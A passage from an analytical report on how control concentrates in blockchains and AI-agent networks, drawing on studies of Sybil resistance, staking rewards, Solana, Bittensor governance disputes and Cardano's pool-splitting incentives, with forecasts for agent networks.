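Without a Sybil cost, rewards that favour small nodes encourage participants to split, and rewards that favour large nodes encourage them to merge. Only rewards exactly proportional to power remove both incentives for every participant. But proportional rewards leave relative sizes unchanged on average, so a small participant could catch up with a large one only by luck. If a participant's share stays constant on average, the chance that it ends up a thousand times larger is at most one in a thousand, since otherwise the average would have risen.

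Kwon and colleagues proved that the probability of reaching the target has an upper limit, which falls towards zero as the initial gap between rich and poor widens. In one of their calculations, the participant at the *δ*-th percentile starts with a ten-thousandth of the richest participant's power, and nobody can gain more than a tenth of the richest participant's starting power in a single step. Even with unlimited time, the chance that these two participants become equal is below about one in 100,000. The gap in Bitcoin was wider. In one mining pool in 2018, the median member had less than a fifteen-thousandth of the largest member's computing power.

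In practice, participants have split their power across multiple accounts. Some blockchains give a fixed number of elected delegates equal pay, which makes control look evenly spread. On GXChain, two accounts had created all 21 active delegates. On Asch, shared names, funding and transfers suggested that one party ran 80 of the 87 delegates.

### What the theorem leaves open

Equal power is a much stricter goal than resistance to capture. Suppose 20 operators have 4% of the votes each and 2,000 others have 0.01% each. Each large operator has 400 times the power of a small one, but it would still take at least nine operators acting together to pass a one-third threshold. The theorem doesn't rule out such a network, which would be good enough for most purposes.

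A trusted organization that checks identities could impose a Sybil cost, for example by charging more for each additional node. Members would then depend on that organization, which someone could also capture. Kwon and colleagues knew of no way to create a Sybil cost without such an organization, but they did not prove that it is impossible.

The model also assumes that participants care only about profit from the system itself, but some have other reasons to take part. On Nano, a payment network that pays no rewards, at least 37 of 64 participants had outside incentives, such as a business that used the network, and these participants held about 80% of the power. Outside incentives can attract participants, but they don't necessarily spread control, since two of Nano's participants held around 45% of the power.

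Under the theorem, the initial distribution also matters, because proportional rewards tend to preserve it. *Centralization in Proof-of-Stake Blockchains* (Srivastava, Damle and Gujar, 2024) compares ways of distributing the first coins. Giving them free to eligible accounts encourages people to misrepresent themselves. Requiring newcomers to destroy coins of an older currency may leave them worse off than if they hadn't joined. Starting with proof of work and later switching to staking, as Ethereum did, passed all the paper's tests in theory. For an agent network, the equivalent decision is how much voting weight to give the founders and first operators.

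### Does staking make the rich richer?

In proof of stake, each reward increases the winner's stake and so their chance of winning again. Fanti, Kogan and colleagues (2018), in *Compounding of Wealth in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies*, warned that this leads to a dramatic concentration of wealth. Their main example is a currency that starts with 50 coins and pays 50 coins per block, as Bitcoin did, but chooses winners by stake. Their formula gives a party that starts with a third of the coins a 31% chance of holding less than 5% in the long run and a 31% chance of holding more than half. These odds assume that everyone follows the rules. The outcome depends mostly on who wins the first few blocks.

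Roşu and Saleh replied that shares stay constant on average. They give the example of ten investors with one coin each and a reward of one coin. With probability 0.1, an investor wins and goes from 1/10 of the coins to 2/11, a gain of 9/110. With probability 0.9, someone else wins and the investor's share falls to 1/11, a loss of 1/110. The expected change is

0.1 × 9/110 − 0.9 × 1/110 = 0.

The same holds for investors of any size. A rich investor wins more often but loses a larger share each time someone else wins.

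Both results are correct, because Fanti and colleagues were concerned with the spread of outcomes and accepted that the average stays the same. The spread depends on how large the initial supply is compared with each reward. If an investor starts with a share *π* and the supply equals *N* rewards, Roşu and Saleh give the variance of the long-run share as *π*(1 − *π*)/(*N* + 1). For an investor who starts with a third, this means:

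| Initial supply, in rewards | Standard deviation of the long-run share, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33 |
| 10 | 14 |
| 100 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 |

Compounding hardly changes the shares of large holders in an established ledger, where each reward is a tiny part of the supply, but it is a danger for a new network that starts with few tokens and pays them out quickly. Roşu and Saleh also cite a study of three proof-of-stake currencies whose ownership stayed about as concentrated as it had been at the start.

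Small holders face more uncertainty. Tang (2022), in *Stability of Shares in the Proof of Stake Protocol*, compared each investor's long-run share with their initial share. An investor who starts with coins worth exactly one reward has a 39% chance of losing at least half of that share and a 14% chance of at least doubling it. By the same formula, someone who starts with a tenth of a reward has about a 62% chance of losing 95% or more. The average share stays the same only because a few small investors get very lucky. Joining a stake pool reduces this risk, which gives small holders another reason to delegate.

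The form of the reward also affects how control concentrates. Fanti and colleagues showed that over a fixed period, the spread in shares is smallest if each reward is a constant percentage of the existing supply. But Tang proved that if such rewards continue forever, one investor ends up with all the shares, and chance determines which one.

None of these models includes money earned elsewhere. *The Financialization of Proof-of-Stake* (Perepelitsa, 2026) includes it, and concentration returns. Investors divide their wealth between staking and an outside investment, while ordinary users keep some coins for payments and stake the rest. The investors' outside profits compound, and they stake part of them. The yield falls as the total stake grows, halving when the stake quadruples. Eventually the yield is too low for ordinary users to keep staking, and only investors stake. In a simulation, this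 happened even though investors started with only 10% of the coins.

The dispute therefore depends on whether the system is closed, meaning that staking rewards are the only source of new wealth. In a closed system, participants' shares of the stake stay constant on average. If some participants can bring in growing profits from outside, they can buy an ever larger share.

The 2026 forecast warrants caution. Investors take over only if the variance of their outside returns exceeds the mean, so an investment that returns 5% a year would need a volatility above 22%, more than a broad share index usually has. Otherwise the amount they stake levels off. The model also leaves out the price of the coin, which heavy buying would normally push up, and the proof is only a sketch. Finally, dominance by investors as a class doesn't amount to capture if thousands of them make decisions separately.

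It is still a useful warning for agent networks, where a large technology company could buy voting weight with income from its other businesses. Roşu and Saleh also assume that staking costs almost nothing, and Solana shows what can happen when it costs more.

### Solana from December 2024 to March 2026

Sokoto and colleagues collected records of every validator and delegator on Solana for 15 months. The number of validators fell by 44.5%, but the number needed to block consensus hardly changed.

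| | December 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Active validators | 1,397 | 775 |
| Validators needed for a third of the stake | about 20 | about 20 |
| Validators needed for two thirds | about 80 | about 80 |
| Delegators | about 450,000 | about 600,000 |

Most of the validators that left had little stake. Their departure did not make the network easier to take over, because the largest 20 already controlled it. But the network lost many of the operators that could have grown into alternatives.

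The main reason was probably money. Every validator, whatever its size, pays voting fees that add up to 2.16 SOL (Solana's currency) per two-day period. With servers included, the cost rose from 2.4 to 2.8 SOL over the study. The median validator initially took in only 2 to 3 SOL. After costs of 2.8 SOL, a validator with revenue of 3 SOL keeps 7% of it, while one with 28 SOL keeps 90%.

At the worst point, 45% of validators were running at a loss. Of those that left, 78% were unprofitable at the time, whereas 71% of those that stayed were profitable on average. There was enough revenue for every validator to make a profit if it had been spread evenly, since the average never fell below 37 SOL, about 13 times the cost.

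These profit figures are estimates, because the study applied the same costs to every validator and some operators may pay less. The price of SOL also fell by about 60%, from $221 to $88, which made servers more expensive in SOL. Sokoto and colleagues accept that some of the exits were a normal response to the network's loss of value.

Subsidies had also inflated the initial number of validators. The Solana Foundation's delegation programme pays new validators' voting costs and matches part of their stake for a year. About 71% of the validators that left had once received this support and became unprofitable after losing it.

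Power was even more concentrated among delegators. Their number grew by about a third, but at any time only 10 to 17 of them controlled a third of the stake, and 80 to 135 controlled two thirds. Many of these large accounts are exchanges or pools that manage other people's money, so the figures measure who directs the stake rather than who owns it. Several accounts held almost exactly 5 million SOL each, possibly because one owner had split a larger holding, so the true number of controllers could be even lower.

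Delegators cannot tell a validator how to vote, but they can move their stake to a validator they prefer. This power is slower and more visible than a validator's. Still, a validator that depends on one large delegator has good reason to do what that delegator wants.

Some of this influence comes from efforts to spread power. Programmes that delegate stake for a purpose directed 17% of the total, more than stake pools (10%) or exchanges (8%). The Solana Foundation's programme, with 5.7%, supports small and new validators. DoubleZero, with 3.1%, favours regions with few validators, and Firedancer, with 1.9%, rewards validators that run an alternative client. Each programme may make validators more diverse, but its organizers decide who qualifies and can withdraw their support.

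The foundation's approval also seems to attract other people's stake. In a statistical model, a typical validator had a 29% chance of increasing its stake over the period, and approval raised this by 32 percentage points. Some of the increase may be the foundation's own stake. But approval also raised the chance of gaining delegators from 16% to 41%, which the foundation's stake alone is unlikely to explain.

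Delegators also responded to price and to failures. About 40 days after a commission cut, a validator was 22 percentage points more likely to have gained stake than one that had not changed its commission. A validator that stopped voting and had not recovered by the next two-day period was 13 percentage points less likely to gain stake. This effect appeared smaller after 40 days, but only nine such cases remained in the data by then. Sokoto and colleagues conclude that delegators reward low prices and official approval more consistently than reliability.

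One proposal is to pay validators less per SOL once their stake rises above the median. The theorem described above predicts that large validators would respond by splitting their stake among several names to keep their income. Running an extra validator costs less than 3 SOL per period, a small part of what the largest ones earn. To prevent this, Solana would need a Sybil cost, an extra expense for operating under several names that outweighs the gain from splitting.

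### Signs of drift to watch

The Nakamoto coefficient for Solana's validators stayed at about 20 while almost half of them left, so a designer watching only that number would have missed the change. Three other measurements would have shown it, and an agent network can collect them from its first month.

**The profit margin of small participants** gives the earliest warning. On Solana, the median validator was already close to a loss in December 2024, before most of the exits. The calculation should exclude subsidies, since they may end. It should also follow the same participants over time, because the median can rise simply when the least profitable ones leave. Solana's median revenue later rose to about 5 SOL for this reason. For agents, the costs include model calls, servers, audits and any deposit the network requires.

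**Exits by small operators** show whether thin margins are having an effect. A useful record includes how much weight each departing operator had, whether it was losing money, and where its weight went. The network may be healthy if new small operators replace those that leave. If nobody replaces them, or their weight goes to the largest operators, the coefficient is likely to fall later.

**The share of weight steered by intermediaries** requires a second count, this time of the parties that decide who receives votes or work. On Solana, this count was 10 to 17, compared with about 20 for validators. In an agent network, the count should include platforms that pick a default agent for their customers and any programme the founders set up to help small operators. If one of these parties approaches the fault threshold, the designer should find out how quickly it could move its weight and whether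 members would notice in time to object.

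## Testing the forecast on AI networks

Ledger members handed control to a few large participants because they got steadier pay, lower costs or less work in return. Some of these reasons also apply to AI agents, but others depend on how ledgers pay their members. The most detailed evidence comes from Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own currency, TAO, for running AI models and for judging each other's output. Stake in the network was highly concentrated, although less so in its older and larger parts. Bittensor's most serious dispute was about who could change the rules.

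### Which forces carry over

Luck affects an agent's income less than a miner's. A pool with a fifth of Bitcoin's computing power wins about 864 blocks a month, which keeps its members' income steady. An agent that wins 864 small jobs a month has an equally steady income on its own, so its operator doesn't need a pool. The exception is a network that pays only for the best answer, where most agents would usually earn nothing.

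Locked stake also matters in only some agent networks. An agent that sells contract reviews for ordinary money has no stake that could compound. Bittensor uses stake, so the risks described for ledgers apply there.

The effect of scale carries over most clearly to the companies that train base models. *Counterweights and Complementarities* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. A provider that sells a billion tasks could recover $100 million by adding ten cents to the price of each, while a rival that sells ten million would have to add $10. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over*, an essay by an AI safety researcher, argues that if progress keeps requiring larger systems, the few parties that can afford them may capture all the value. Neither work measures market shares. Operators that rent a model pay for each use, so a small operator's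 cost per job may be close to a large one's. Scale should therefore lead to more concentration among model providers than among operators.

Default choices should matter at least as much in agent networks as on ledgers. A company that wants an invoice checked will probably use the agent its software suggests rather than compare hundreds. Whoever sets that default directs work without owning any agents, much as a stake pool directs votes.

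Operators can copy AI agents, which has no equivalent in ledgers. A miner needs twice as many machines to double its power, but an operator can copy an agent's instructions and settings in seconds, and the copies use computing power only while they work. If every agent has a vote, an operator can add votes at almost no cost by making idle copies. Copying also removes a limit on growth, because the best contract-reviewing agent could take every job on the market without its operator hiring or training anyone. But newcomers can copy a successful agent too if its operator publishes the design.

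### How Bittensor pays for AI work

Bittensor consists of subnets, each a separate market for one kind of AI work, such as generating text or images. Miners do this work, and validators send them tasks and score the results. Until February 2025, miners received 41% of each subnet's new TAO, validators and their delegators another 41%, and the subnet's creator 18%, according to *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025).

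About every 72 minutes, the blockchain collected the validators' scores. For each miner, it found the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake had given or exceeded. It then lowered any higher score to that level, a step called clipping.

Suppose three validators with 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake score a miner at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. Validators with only 40% of the stake gave a score of 0.9, but those with 75% gave at least 0.5, so the first validator's score falls to 0.5. The miner's stake-weighted total is then 0.45 instead of 0.61. The miners share their 41% in proportion to these totals.

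Clipping stops a minority of validators from inflating a friend's pay, but it gives a majority full control. If a validator with more than half of the stake scores a miner at zero, no higher score has enough support. Clipping then reduces the other validators' scores for that miner to zero, and the miner earns nothing.

Validators earned more if they held more stake and if they consistently backed the miners that other validators also scored highly. The system rewarded agreement with the stake-weighted majority because the blockchain had no independent way to check the work. A validator could therefore earn money by copying other validators' scores without testing anything.

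### What the stake records show

Lui and Sun collected 6.66 million daily records from a service that publishes Bittensor's blockchain records. They cover 121,567 wallets in all 64 active subnets, from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. Lui and Sun both work at FLock.io, another decentralized AI company, so they may have an interest in how Bittensor is perceived. The table converts their HHI figures to the scale used earlier for mining pools.

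| Measure | Median subnet | Range across subnets |
|---|---|---|
| Stake held by the top 1% of wallets | 90% | 38% to nearly 100% |
| The same, validators only | 66% | 30% to 98% |
| Rewards received by the top 1% of wallets | 24% | 12% to 57% |
| HHI of stake | 886 | 335 to 9,997 |
| HHI of stake, validators only | 600 | 335 to 4,708 |

In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake. Lui and Sun conclude that a few wallets could take over most subnets.

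The percentages exaggerate the problem somewhat, because many wallets belong to miners who have little stake and don't score anyone. The wallet counts may also be misleading. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) gives a limit of 256 participants per subnet, but Lui and Sun counted 10,000 to 20,000 wallets in some, probably including wallets that had already left. One percent could therefore mean one or two wallets in a small subnet and 200 in a large one.

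The HHI gives a better idea of how many wallets an attack would need. If *k* wallets hold half of the stake, the squares of their percentage shares add up to at least 2,500/*k*. A majority therefore requires at least three wallets when the HHI is 886, and at least five when it is 600. By this measure, stake in the median subnet was less concentrated than Bitcoin mining, which had an HHI of 1,491 with every pool counted separately. But one person can own several wallets, so there may be fewer controllers than wallets.

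Lui and Sun also examined whether better performance earned higher rewards. Among validators, reward had a correlation of roughly 0.80 to 0.95 with stake, where 1 is a perfect match, and about 0.5 with performance. Among miners, the correlations were 0.50 to 0.80 for stake and only 0.10 to 0.30 for performance.

They take this as evidence that money counts for more than quality. But their performance score measures how far validators agree, which may be a poor guide to quality. A miner's own stake plays no part in the pay formula they describe. Successful miners may have left their earnings staked, which would produce the same correlation.

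Older subnets tended to have a lower HHI (a correlation of −0.59), contrary to the forecast that control concentrates over time. The index levelled off near 800 after about six months. Subnets with more wallets also tended to have a lower HHI (−0.67). Bitcoin mining, by contrast, became more concentrated after 2017. The subnet data don't prove that individual subnets became less concentrated as they aged, because Lui and Sun covered only active subnets, and the most concentrated ones may have closed early. Still, the data don't support the idea that stake in a subnet inevitably ends up in fewer wallets.

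### A cap on large stakes

To make takeovers harder, Lui and Sun proposed limiting how much of a wallet's stake counts. They simulated a cap at the 88th percentile, so that each of the largest 12% of wallets would count only as much as the wallet at that percentile. The median share of wallets needed for a majority rose from 1% or 2% to about 20%, with similar results for daily, weekly and monthly data. In a full subnet of 256 participants, a majority would require about 51 wallets instead of three to five.

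Gentler formulas, which count each extra token for less than the one before, made a majority only two to three times harder to assemble. Lui and Sun considered the 88% cap the best compromise between improving security and preserving large holders' influence.

The simulation assumes that large holders would not react, but they could regain their full weight by splitting their stake among several wallets. Splitting is especially effective against a percentile cap. An attacker whose equally large wallets make up slightly more than 12% of all wallets would own the one at the 88th percentile, so the cap would equal the size of the attacker's wallets and no longer restrict them. In a full subnet, this takes about 32 wallets. The limited number of places makes splitting harder, but it doesn't in itself create a Sybil cost.

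Lui and Sun also tested ways to pay miners more for performance. Small bonuses raised the correlation between performance and pay by at most 0.04. Basing miners' pay entirely on the performance score raised the correlation by 0.36 but almost eliminated the link between stake and pay.

### After the rules changed in February 2025

Bittensor introduced a system called Dynamic TAO the day after Lui and Sun's data end. Until then, the 64 largest validators had decided how much new TAO each subnet received. Now each subnet has its own token, which people buy with TAO from an automated pool. Subnets that attract more money receive more new TAO.

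This could make the largest subnets grow faster and faster, but Maymin found a counteracting effect. In theory, adding newly issued TAO to a pool raises the token's price by a proportion equal to about twice the amount added divided by the TAO already in the pool. One new TAO would raise the price by 0.2% in a pool of 1,000 TAO but by only 0.002% in a pool of 100,000.

Across 128 subnets from February 2025 to March 2026, tokens in the smallest third by market value outperformed those in the largest third by an average of 1.01 percentage points a day. The gap fell from 1.17 to 0.51 points after Bittensor halved the supply of new TAO in December 2025, a drop close to what the theory predicts. Investors with more than about $10,000 could not have exploited the gap because their own trades would have moved prices too much. Maymin co-owns a project on Bittensor.

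Two papers from Flowsniper Research, which runs a validator itself, look at the returns validators pay stakers. *The Subnet Hierarchy* reports that four validators pay the best return on 91% of the 128 subnets, and *Root Reborn* adds that one of the four does so on 52%. These figures suggest where delegators who compare returns would send their stake. They do not measure how much stake the four validators hold, although *Root Reborn* treats them as if they did.

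One company also appears in several layers, which an analyst who counted holders, validators and funds separately would miss. Digital Currency Group is reportedly among the largest holders of TAO and is the indirect parent of Grayscale, which is seeking to list a TAO fund on a stock exchange, according to TAO Daily's *Grayscale Files Amended S-1 for Bittensor Trust*. Another Digital Currency Group subsidiary, Yuma, has more than $200 million staked on Bittensor, according to Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise*.

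Each of these figures measures either returns or the holdings of a single group, so none shows whether stake became more or less concentrated after February 2025.

### The Covenant AI dispute

On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Covenant AI ran three subnets and had trained a language model, Covenant-72B, with more than 70 independent contributors. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control of a network described as having no controller.

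As The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports, Dare alleged that Steeves decided on upgrades alone, although three people formally shared that power. He also accused Steeves of suspending payments of new TAO to Covenant's subnets, shutting down its infrastructure, removing its power to moderate its own channels, and selling tokens to pressure the company. TAO's price fell 15% within two hours.

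Steeves denied most of this the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He wrote that he could not suspend payments and had no privileges beyond those of other TAO holders. He said he had sold some of the subnets' tokens because the subnets weren't running, and that the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that Steeves described as honest criticism. He did not respond to the charge that he controlled upgrades.

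The two accounts of the payments are partly compatible. Under the rules in force since November 2025, a subnet's share of new TAO depended on how much money flowed into it, so any large holder could reduce the subnet's income by selling. Steeves would have needed no special access to do this. But whoever controls upgrades can also rewrite the payment rules, so the charge he left unanswered is the most important one.

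Bittensor's own documents support part of that charge. *Governance* says that three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation control all upgrades, and that members have no vote on the blockchain. *Chain consensus* says that only an approved group of computers can produce blocks, so buying a majority of the stake would not give an attacker control of block production.

The evidence that Steeves personally directed the three keyholders is weaker. Unchained reports that a new website, which published material from several whistleblowers, attributed 38 of 41 upgrades to infrastructure he controlled and said the other two keyholders signed within minutes. However, according to the summary in TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation*, Steeves admitted in a June essay that he and a small group of engineers still set the network's direction. He argued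 that AI moves too fast for democratic decisions, compared Bittensor to Bitcoin's early years under Nakamoto, and said he hoped to give up control within about 18 months.

Control over Bittensor's rules was therefore concentrated. The network was also captured if Steeves used that control against other members, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether he did. Cutler (2026), in *IN BRIEF*, reports that Astrid Intelligence, a company with an interest in Bittensor, cited the network's continued operation as evidence that no single participant could disrupt it. But a network can keep running while someone steers it or excludes a member, so continued operation rules out only the kind of capture that stops the network.

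### Changes since April

Bittensor has changed its rules many times since the dispute, but the same three keys still control upgrades. Under a planned replacement, two of the three keyholders would have to approve each proposal before it went to a group of at most 32 large stakers and subnet owners. Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) gives this group one to two days to cancel a proposal, which would require 51% of the votes, or 17 of 32. If the group did nothing, the proposal would take effect. The plan was not yet in operation in August, and Bittensor's *Releases*, which runs to October and also lists upcoming versions, does not mention its launch.

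Steeves responded to Covenant's departure with a new way to decide who owns a subnet. Members lock up a subnet's tokens, and their claim to ownership depends on how many they lock and for how long. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade* describes a plan to use this method first on Covenant's three subnets, so that other members could take them over.

Bittensor introduced ownership based on locked tokens in July. In August, it set an 18% threshold that a single account must meet, and announced that this raised the cost of a takeover back above its level before the previous release. That implies the previous release had accidentally lowered it. The system lets members replace an owner who has left, but it could also let a wealthy outsider replace an owner who is still working.

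Other changes affect who gets paid. Since July, subnets with too little demand lose most or all of their new TAO, which favours larger subnets. Since October, a subnet's owner can take up to 33% of the new TAO, up from 18%. An upcoming optional scheme appears to let the validator with the most stake set miners' pay by itself, which would remove clipping's protection against minorities.

Validators have also gained influence over other people's rewards. Nearly half of all TAO is staked on the root network, which is outside the ordinary subnets. According to Bittensor's *Root Reborn*, these stakers earned about 983 TAO a day, or 26% of all new TAO, and the July update let their validators choose which subnets' tokens to put those rewards into. In August, Bittensor limited how much of the rewards a validator could put into any one subnet.

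A forecast based only on Lui and Sun's stake data would have missed most of this. Within four months, a few people changed who owns subnets, which subnets earn money and how much their owners can take. In a young network, control over upgrades can matter more than gradual changes in who holds stake.

### Measuring the other shared layers

Agents also depend on layers that don't involve stake. They run on base models, receive money through payment services and find customers in marketplaces. Many also use orchestration tools, which divide a job into parts and assign each part to an agent. The forecast below for these layers relies on costs and incentives because it has no measured shares to draw on.

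Industry-wide market shares would answer only part of the question in any case. A model provider with 20% of the world market might run 70% of the agents in one network. A designer can measure the shares within the network from its own records:

| Layer | What to count | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Jobs and votes that depend on each provider | Counting registered agents, many of them idle |
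| Payment services | Value paid through each service | Counting services that nobody uses as alternatives |
| Marketplaces | Jobs that begin with each marketplace's suggestion | Counting listings |
| Orchestration tools | Jobs that each tool assigns | Treating a tool that operators run themselves like one its maker controls |

It matters who runs a tool, because an operator who runs it on its own computers can refuse an update, but if the tool's maker runs it, the maker can redirect every job that passes through it. Two marketplaces that use the same ranking service count as one controller for the order in which agents appear.

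### Does the comparison with ledgers mislead?

The best argument against the comparison is that most trade between agents doesn't need a shared decision. Everyone who uses Bitcoin has to accept the same next block, so a majority of miners can impose its choice on all of them. A retailer that dislikes one contract reviewer can hire another, regardless of what other buyers do. Even if three companies sell most contract reviews, they have no power over a buyer who can leave. Switching to another base model may take only a new setting and some tests, while miners have to buy machines and stakers have to lock up money.

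Bittensor provides some support for this view. Stake was less concentrated in older subnets, the opposite of what the history of Bitcoin mining would suggest. The main dispute was over power that the founders had never given up, rather than control that members had gradually handed over.

Li and colleagues see a more basic difference, which is that AI tends towards centralization because it needs huge amounts of data and computing power, while blockchains tend towards decentralization by design. That would make ledgers a poor guide to AI, but mining pools and large stakers show that blockchains concentrate too. Li and colleagues also accept that using a blockchain doesn't guarantee decentralization.

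The ability to leave is a better objection, but it has limits. A buyer can leave a bad reviewer only after noticing that the reviews are bad, which is hard when only an expert can judge the work. A seller who leaves a marketplace loses its ratings unless other marketplaces accept them. And if every alternative uses the same payment service or base model, a buyer who changes sellers still depends on whoever controls that service or model.

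The comparison is therefore most useful for the layers that all members share and for votes that bind everyone. It is much less useful for predicting how many companies will sell a given kind of work, and it does not show that concentration is inevitable. *All Watched Over* similarly argues about AI in general that people and institutions can choose to give up some efficiency to keep power spread out.

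### The forecast and what would refute it

The forecast covers agent networks that anyone can join, that have at least 100 operators, and whose designers have set no limits on any party's share. It applies two years after launch. The percentages are judgements based on the evidence above, because there are too few such networks to calculate them from.

| Forecast | Confidence | Evidence against it |
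|---|---|---|
| In at least one essential layer, one or two controllers can pass the fault threshold | 85% | Four or more of ten networks need at least three controllers in every layer |
| One base-model provider serves more than a third of the jobs | 65% | Most networks divide their jobs among providers so that none has a third |
| Three operators do more than half of the work | 40% | Would look too low if most networks reached this level |

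Confidence in the first forecast is high mainly because founders often keep the power to change the rules, as Bittensor's did. If the forecast holds for 85% of networks and the networks are independent, a sample of ten would include four or more exceptions only about 5% of the time. The sample must not be hand-picked, and the count must include whoever controls upgrades.

The second forecast is less certain because operators can switch models, and a competitor with a similar price or quality could divide the market. The third is the least certain because copying helps a successful operator grow quickly but also lets rivals enter. Lui and Sun's results on older subnets give some reason to expect control to become less concentrated.

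Bittensor could provide an early test of whether control spreads as networks age. Its stake records are public, so a researcher could repeat Lui and Sun's calculation for the period since February 2025, following the same subnets over time and including those that closed. If the HHI of validators' stake fell within most subnets as they aged, even when wallets with a common owner were counted as one, designers would have less reason to restrict operators and could focus on upgrades and other shared layers. If the HHI rose, the figure in the third forecast would need to be raised.

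## Deciding who gets in and how much weight each agent carries

Before launch, a designer has to decide who may join the network and how much each member's vote or rating counts. Any such rule ties weight to something an attacker will try to buy, borrow or forge.

### Five ways to give agents weight

| Weight comes from | What an attacker needs | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Being an agent (one agent, one vote) | More agents | Almost none, since a new agent costs a few cents at most |
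| Stake | Tokens, or control of other people's tokens | The price of the tokens |
| Reputation | Good ratings, from fake customers or from real small jobs | Proof that the rated jobs took place |
| Verified identity | Other people's credentials, or help from whoever issues them | The price of borrowing a name, and the issuer's honesty |
| Links of trust | Honest members who will vouch for the attacker | The limit each honest member sets |

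Stake is expensive to buy, but exchanges and staking companies control large amounts that belong to their customers. An attacker can earn a reputation honestly on small jobs and then cheat on a large one.

Elections can also give participants weight out of proportion to their support. The blockchain EOS gives its 21 elected block producers equal power, however many votes each received. At one point in 2018, producers representing 2.2% of stakeholders could have halted the network, according to *Reward Sharing Schemes for Stake Pools* (Brünjes, Kiayias and colleagues, 2018).

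A network can use different rules for different decisions. It might weight agents by stake when they agree on payment records, count verified owners in votes on rule changes, and use links of trust to decide how much a buyer may pay a stranger.

### Why large holders split their accounts

Designers often want large holders to have less than a proportional say. They can count the square root of each account's stake, or ignore everything above a cap. Both rules apply to each account separately, so a large holder can get around them by splitting its stake across several accounts, as with the square-root rewards described earlier.

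Suppose one member holds 100 units of stake and ten others hold 10 each. Under the square-root rule, the large holder has a weight of 10 and the others have weights of about 3.16 each, or 31.6 together. The large holder's share is 10/41.6, or 24%. If it splits its stake across 100 accounts of one unit each, its weight rises to 100 and its share to 100/131.6, or 76%.

With a cap of 5 units per account, the large holder starts with 5 of 55 units, or 9%. If it splits its holdings into twenty accounts of 5 units each, all of them count, and it has 100 of 150 units, or 67%.

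| Rule | Share with one account | Share after splitting | Accounts needed to pass one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account, one vote | 9% | 91% (100 accounts) | 6 |
| Proportional to stake | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Square root of stake | 24% | 76% (100 accounts) | 3 |
| Cap of 5 units | 9% | 67% (20 accounts) | 6 |

After splitting, the large holder has more power under the square root or the cap than it would if the network counted stake, because the rules still reduce the weight of the ten small members, who have kept one account each. If they all split too, everyone returns to a proportional share, and the only effect of the rules is to create extra accounts.

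Caps and curved weights therefore need identity checks or a real cost to creating fake identities, as expected from the impossibility theorem described earlier. The stake cap proposed for Bittensor needs one of these protections too.

The Sybil cost also has to be high enough to make an attack unprofitable. Under the cap, the large holder needs five extra accounts to pass a one-third threshold. If winning the vote is worth $10,000 to it, each extra account would have to cost more than $2,000. Under the square-root rule, it needs only two extra accounts, so each would have to cost more than $5,000.

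### Cardano's attempt to make splitting unattractive

Cardano, a proof-of-stake blockchain, has tried since 2020 to discourage splitting without checking anyone's identity. Owners of its currency, ADA, delegate their stake to pools. A pool's rewards grow with its stake only up to a cap of 1/*k* of the supply, where *k* is the number of pools the designers want. Cardano sets *k* at 500, so the cap is about 77 million ADA. Beyond the cap, a pool's voting weight still grows with its stake but its rewards don't, so its members earn less per ADA and have a reason to move to another pool.

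A cap alone would invite operators to open a second pool, so the scheme adds a bonus for the operator's own stake in the pool, called the pledge. For a pool that has reached the cap, the reward is proportional to

*σ* + *αλ*,

where *σ* is the pool's share of the stake, *λ* is the share that its operator pledges, and *α* sets the strength of the bonus. Cardano uses *α* = 0.3. A full pool whose operator pledges nothing gets 1/1.3, or 77%, of the maximum reward. An operator who owns enough ADA to fill one pool can earn 100% there, but if the operator spreads the same pledge over ten full pools, each earns only 79%. Delegators should then prefer pools run by operators who have not split.

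Brünjes and colleagues proved that this game has an equilibrium with exactly *k* pools of equal size. They also showed that an operator who wants more pools needs proportionally more stake.

The Blockchain Technology Lab at the University of Edinburgh, which helped design Cardano, later simulated operators who could run several pools. Its *Pool Splitting Behaviour and Equilibrium Properties in Cardano's Rewards Scheme* (2022) describes a run with 1,000 stakeholders and a target of ten pools. Ten separate operators ran the ten pools when *α* was 0.3, but one operator ran half of the ten pools when *α* was 0.003. The lab concluded that Cardano's setting was sufficient under these conditions, but warned that anyone rich enough to fill a pool alone might still open several, and that a much higher setting would favour the rich.

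Operators on the real network run multiple pools anyway. In April 2026, Cardano had 733 pools large enough to produce blocks regularly, well above the target of 500. But Henin (2026), in *Where stake concentrates across the pool population*, traced 449 of them to 83 entities, which held 76.7% of the stake in those 733 pools. All but 12 of these entities ran more than one such pool.

The published shares imply that between 15 and 25 entities held more than half of this stake. With 500 equal and independent pools, a majority would have required 251 of them. The true number may be lower than 15, because the method misses operators who run each of their pools on separate computers. A slightly different count in *spo incentives*, published by Input Output, the company that develops Cardano, shows the number of such entities growing from 23 to 85 while independent single-pool operators fell from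 555 to 291.

The pledge bonus was too small to stop this. ADA pledged to a full pool earned a bonus of at most 0.68% a year, compared with about 2.3% for delegating it. Of the 48 entities large enough to fill a pool, 42 pledged less than 2% of the stake they managed. Ten of these were exchanges and institutional staking firms, which cannot pledge their customers' money. Henin found that the other 32 could have pledged but chose not to.

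Delegators didn't avoid operators who ran several pools with almost no pledge. Input Output's *The operator's revenue versus the delegator's share* reports that 65.9% of small delegators used such pools. These pools returned 2.18% a year, while comparable pools run by single-pool operators returned 2.34%, a difference that is easy to miss. Operators also had a strong reason to expand, since the median single-pool operator earned about $6,250 a year and needed a second pool to earn reasonable pay for the work.

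One of two changes that Cardano's members have discussed, CIP-0050, would in effect pay no reward to pools without a pledge (Henin, 2026). This would make splitting into several pools expensive for operators who have to use their own money, but exchanges could take part only by buying their own ADA.
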